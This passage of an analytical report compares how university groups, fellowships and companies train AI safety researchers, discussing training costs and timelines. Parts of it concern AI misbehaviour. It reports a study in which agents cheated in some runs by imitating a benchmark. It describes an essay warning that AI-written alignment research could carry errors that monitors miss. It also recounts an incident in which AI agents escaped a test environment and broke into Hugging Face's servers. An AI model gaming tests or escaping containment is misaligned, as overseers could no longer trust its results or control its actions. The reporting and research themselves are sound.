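By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay asking AI companies to slow development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Krueger welcomed this but said it did not go far enough. He told Vennavally-Rao that the world needed "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium" on developing frontier AI (*Human extinction 'just a matter of time' if AI slowdown doesn't go far enough*, 2026).

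### Where the students went

Seven PhD students can be linked to Krueger by name. He also had seven in January 2023, but they may not be the same people, since Bruno Mlodozeniec only started that month.

| Student | Supervisors | Start | Doctorate | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Chung | Krueger | 2021 or later | Finished | Founder of Dualverse AI |
| Usman Anwar | Krueger | By 2022 | Final year in 2026 | PhD student |
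| Lauro Langosco | Krueger | By 2022 | Under way in 2023 | Unknown |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Krueger, Turner | Unknown | Under way in 2025 | PhD student |
| Bruno Mlodozeniec | Turner, Krueger, Schölkopf | January 2023 | Under way | PhD student |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Huszár, Krueger | Unknown | Under way in April 2025 | Visiting fellow at Oxford |
| Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui | Krueger | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

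Chung is the only one who has definitely completed his doctorate. His thesis was about training AI systems to learn to plan without a hand-designed planning method. He then started Dualverse AI, which builds AI agents for scientific discovery. Its main product so far is the Station, a simulated research community in which agents discuss ideas, run experiments and publish papers. Chung reports that it has solved mathematical problems that other AI systems had not. His homepage lists alignment among his interests, but the company's stated goal is to speed up science. Krueger has therefore trained at least one person whose work makes AI more capable, though he campaigns to stop such work at the frontier.

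Rajkumar has had the most visible influence on policy. He advised the British government for two years and left in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). He helped create the AI Safety Institute, which Krueger joined, as well as the AI Safety Summit and the country's supercomputing programme. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also lists him as a vice-chair leading the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A profile from SCAI (2025), a Singapore conference on AI, shows he was still completing his PhD that April. Only a small share of this influence can be credited to KASL, because Rajkumar had another supervisor, a scholarship from Twitter and earlier research experience at Mila, and his Computational and Biological Learning Lab profile shows he was already interested in policy.

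Krueger kept supervising at least some of his Cambridge students after he moved. Anwar's homepage, which includes papers from 2026, still lists him as supervisor, and Krueger co-authored one of those papers. Krasheninnikov published with him in 2025. Krasheninnikov and Mlodozeniec could also turn to Richard Turner at Cambridge, and Rajkumar to Ferenc Huszár. The other four students name only Krueger as a supervisor, so his departure put them at greater risk.

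The group had no way to replace Krueger. Cambridge applicants must name a supervisor, so nobody could apply to join KASL there after he left. His chair in Montreal could have funded a successor group, but by 2026 he had concluded that campaigning was a better use of his time. A faculty-led group can therefore stop growing because its professor moves or changes his mind, even if its research is going well and its funders are still willing to support it.

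The ERA Fellowship listed two of the group's members as mentors, Langosco in 2023 and Anwar in 2024. One of its fellows, Karim Abdel Sadek, was also an intern at KASL, according to the fellowship's *Our Fellows*, and his project there became the paper on minimax regret.

Fazl Barez has gone furthest in training others. In 2024 he was a research fellow at Oxford affiliated with KASL, and he is now one of two principal investigators at Oxford's TSG Lab, which lists four graduate students. Krueger had hoped in 2021 that people from his group would go on to train others like this, but Barez was never his PhD student and had ties to at least two other safety organisations while affiliated with KASL.

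### The forecast of ten researchers

Five years after Krueger forecast about 10 new researchers, seven PhD students are known, one of whom is confirmed to have graduated. Adding Abdel Sadek, Barez and Thomas Coste, who led the work on combining reward models, brings the total to ten. But if a professor's total includes interns and affiliates, an industry mentor's should too, which would raise the estimate of 3 for industry. The list of students is incomplete, and Langosco and Siddiqui may well have finished by now.

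It is even harder to tell how many of them became safety researchers because of KASL. Krasheninnikov had worked with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI before Cambridge and had published with Rohin Shah in 2019. Langosco had taken part in AI Safety Camp. Both would probably have entered the field anyway, so Adam Gleave's estimate of six months to a year saved is a better measure of the benefit in their cases than a whole career.

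Chung and Siddiqui are the students KASL is most likely to have brought into AI safety from outside. Chung had worked on biologically inspired learning, and Siddiqui had come from an internship at the chip company NVIDIA with a broad interest in how deep learning works. They are also the students with the least evidence of having stayed in the field, since Chung's company works on scientific discovery rather than safety and Siddiqui's present job is unknown.

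The answer might be different for a group starting now. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", so professors willing to supervise it were scarce in 2021. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the same publication that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was not short of students.

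## How university groups compare with companies and nonprofits in 2026

AI safety has grown quickly since Krueger founded his group. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical research in 2025, and another 500 on subjects such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The author sorted organisations by research topic, not by whether they were universities, companies or nonprofits. The figures for individual companies also look low. Google DeepMind is listed with 30 people, but a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and estimated that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher, which would put technical research at 900 to 1,200 people. University researchers are probably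 even harder to count, since a professor who supervises two safety students alongside five others does not look like a safety organisation. In a reply to Vaipan, the author suspected that academic numbers had grown faster than those at new organisations linked to effective altruism.

### How many people each setting trains

MATS, a nonprofit, runs 10- to 12-week fellowships in which people do a research project with a mentor. It reported in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that it had had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of them now work in AI safety or security. Those roughly 357 people equal almost a third of the whole field in the 2025 count. Around 10% of fellows have co-founded AI safety startups. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs one of them, Apollo Research, said in the same announcement that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

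The 80% figure is hard to check, but an earlier survey gives some idea of how far off it could be. In 2024, 72 graduates of the first four programmes replied, or 46% of those eligible. Richards reported for MATS that 78% of them worked in alignment research, with well over a third of that group working independently rather than in a job. If none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36%. Few graduates seem to have gone into making AI more capable. One respondent (1.4%) reported doing so, though a correction to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three.

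It is also unclear whether MATS fellows would have done the same work anyway, a question Rohin Shah raised about mentoring in 2021. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, so the programme can pick people who already have good prospects. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may help one applicant beat another to a job without adding anybody to the field. MATS warns that the survey drew mostly engaged and successful alumni.

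MATS is much bigger than KASL because it has more than 100 mentors. Each mentor has trained at most four or five fellows on average over four years, while Krueger trained about ten people in five years, including interns and affiliates. MATS and KASL also differ less in the amount of supervised research than in headcount. A summer cohort of 120 fellows does about 28 person-years of work in 12 weeks, and seven Cambridge PhDs of three to four years each total 21 to 28 person-years.

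Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which weakens Krueger's 2021 estimate that someone in industry would train only about 3 researchers in five years. Anthropic also has its own fellowship. Professors can mentor MATS fellows too, and Krueger has a mentor profile on the MATS website.

Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, lists 39 people he has mentored since 2016, 27 of them since 2021. Ten now work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Others are at government institutes, at nonprofits or on PhD programmes. Krueger was one of the first people Evans mentored. Evans did some of this mentoring while at Oxford, so the list doesn't reflect nonprofit mentoring alone. He recommends that people who want to join his team apply for a six-month fellowship, and he expects to hire some of the fellows afterwards. A nonprofit can therefore see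 six months of someone's work before offering them a job, whereas a professor commits to a student for three or four years at the start.

### A university group with more than one professor

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell leads, is a useful comparison because, unlike KASL, it can continue if one professor leaves. CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty members across Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, as well as research staff and postdocs.

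Not all ten work mainly on safety. Emma Pierson, for example, applies machine learning to inequality and healthcare. But a centre that includes researchers like her can reach academics and students with no prior interest in existential risk, as Adam Gleave had hoped KASL would.

Gleave was a PhD student at CHAI from 2017 to 2023 and founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. This is close to what Krueger wanted from his own students, though it took six years. Another CHAI researcher, Karthika Mohan, left a postdoctoral position in 2021 and became an assistant professor at Oregon State University, where she can train students, as Krueger assumed in his compounding estimate. Two examples are too few to estimate how often CHAI's alumni go on to found safety organizations or train students.

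### What a year of training costs

Open Philanthropy once recommended $520,000 over four years for three students and a postdoc at the University of Toronto. If all four worked for the full period, the grant paid for $32,500 per person per year.

That is cheap because other people pay for much of what a student needs. The university normally pays the professor's salary and provides the building, and students may also have scholarships or teaching income. The cost per student seems higher under other grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's $250,000 for a single PhD comes to $62,500 a year over four years. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's students at Berkeley, without saying how many. That grant would support 11 students at once at the Toronto rate, so the cost per student was probably higher.

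A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received $15,000 for living costs and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. Over a full year, those rates would come to $65,000 and $52,000. The living allowance would be twice the Toronto figure, and MATS also provides housing, meals, travel and a research manager. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, which would come to $156,000 over a year. Neither programme's figures include the mentors' time, much of which their employers presumably pay for.

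MATS compares better with a PhD on cost per person than on cost per year of research. A summer fellow costs $27,000 before housing and other extras, while a PhD student costs $130,000 over four years at the Toronto rate. A donor could fund nearly five fellowships for the price of one PhD, but together they would provide little more than a year of research. The better choice depends on whether a fellow mainly needs an introduction to the field or several years of practice.

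Safety researchers at companies cost donors the least because the companies pay them, but the companies also choose what they work on.

### How much a delay matters

In 2022 a commenter replied to Krueger that research done later is worth much less, because each person's contribution matters less as the field grows. The commenter estimated a 20-fold loss per decade from the field's growth, partly offset by a 2-fold gain because the problem becomes easier to work on, for a net loss of 10-fold. Someone else guessed 3- to 5-fold.

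If value falls by a factor of D per decade, a researcher who starts t years from now counts as D^(−t/10) of one who starts today. For a five-year delay, this gives:

| Loss per decade | Ten researchers in five years | Three researchers in five years | Three researchers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 5-fold | 4.5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 3-fold | 5.8 | 1.7 | 3 |

The discount does not change Krueger's ratio of 10 to 3 if both groups of trainees arrive at the same time, but it matters when the alternative is work somebody can do now. At the 10-fold rate, ten researchers in five years are worth barely more than three today, so a professor who gave up much of their own research to train them might achieve less overall. At the 3-fold rate, the ten are worth nearly twice as much.

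The growth figures fit the lower estimates better. In the 2025 count, technical staff were growing at 21% a year, or 6.7-fold over a decade. With the same 2-fold gain, the loss is about 3.4-fold. At the rate implied by a doubling from 300 to 600 in three years, the loss would be about 5-fold. Both calculations count only people, and the loss would be much larger if AI systems began to do a large share of the research.

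The calculation also leaves out the work students do before they graduate, although some of the value of a PhD comes with little delay. Langosco and colleagues posted their work on goal misgeneralization in 2021, the year KASL started, and most of the group's other papers had PhD students among their main authors.

### Training people when forecasts disagree

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a student who started a Cambridge PhD in autumn 2026 would finish two or three years too late to do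 much research that AI could not do better. A MATS fellow who finished on 4 December 2026 would have at most a year to do such research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. Patel (2026) interviewed him alongside Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems can keep making AI research much more productive with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil put the chance that this would lead to an explosive acceleration within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If full automation arrives on Erdil's median date, the same PhD student would have about ten years of work after graduating.

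If the two dates are equally likely, that student can expect about five useful years after graduation, and the MATS fellow about seven. The difference is smaller than one might expect from the argument over timelines, because most of the expected years for both come from the possibility that Erdil is right. If the earlier date has a 90% chance, however, the student can expect one year and the fellow about two.

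A single forecast may also be a poor basis for a four-year decision. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland's group gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as the group now thinks it has. The new estimate relies heavily on a report about Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

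### What AI can already do for safety research

The value of training people also depends on which parts of research AI takes over first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents one problem at a time, such as deception, reward hacking or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes). Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the problem out of a small open model, ran the training for about 30 minutes on one GPU and was scored on public benchmarks. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden to check that the improvement was real. The agents' methods reduced all ten problems and mostly preserved the models' general abilities.

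For comparison, 28 people spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, about as much experience as a Cambridge student has late in a PhD. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. But when the researchers started new runs from the human ideas, the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction.

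An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus GPU costs. A small university group could afford that, so automation may help understaffed groups more than well-staffed companies.

These problems were unusually easy to automate because benchmarks already existed for them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, a task with no existing benchmark. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. Baig and colleagues point out that automating safety research requires models to do well at such hard-to-verify tasks. However, their test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the researchers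 may have preferred the worse proposals.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why weak judgement could be dangerous. An AI that is not trying to sabotage the work could still produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned a system. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data that imitated a benchmark. Monitors could look for this cheating because the rules were clear, but a mistaken argument about how a future system will behave is harder to catch.

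People who can choose good questions and find errors in AI-written research should therefore stay useful longer than people who mainly run experiments. If that judgement takes years to develop, this favours long supervision, and a PhD offers much more supervision than a 12-week fellowship. But this argument holds only if there are enough years left and supervisors change what they teach. A PhD spent mostly on tuning methods against benchmarks would train someone for work that AI agents already do well.

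### Access and independence

Access to unreleased models now strengthens Rohin Shah's case for working at a company. Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on open models that a university could download, but they also had agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, it scored close to the version Anthropic released on the ten problems. An outside group could not have run that test without Anthropic's cooperation.

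The case for universities has more to do with freedom. In *Freedom and Purpose*, David Bau (2025) drew on the 20 years he spent making products in industry before becoming a professor. He thinks the two settings look alike when money is plentiful, because companies let researchers publish and universities can afford equipment. When conditions get harder, he thinks companies give up freedom to protect their money and hardware, while professors accept less money to stay free. Bau saw this happening at AI companies, where researchers who had recently spoken and collaborated freely now had to keep secrets and work on products. He did not think this was wrong, and had loved working in industry.

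Professors can still depend on a few donors, as Krueger did. Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for Bau's own work on interpreting language models, according to its grants database. A donor usually cannot sack a professor but can decline to renew a grant. When that happens, the professor can fall back on a university salary, which staff at most safety nonprofits don't have.

OpenAI showed how much control a company has over its researchers in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. Evans lists Korbak and Balesni as former mentees. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an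 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

OpenAI rejected this. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not describe the violations, and the letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

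Either way, the company decided what counted as sensitive and whether the researchers kept their access. The three feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because staff who do not know what the violation was cannot be sure how to avoid it. A professor would have been much less likely to be dismissed for talking to METR, but would probably not have had the information METR needed.

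METR is a nonprofit whose staff did not depend on OpenAI for their jobs, and it was able to publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. But it could investigate from inside only because OpenAI had invited it. In their letter, the dismissed researchers urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.
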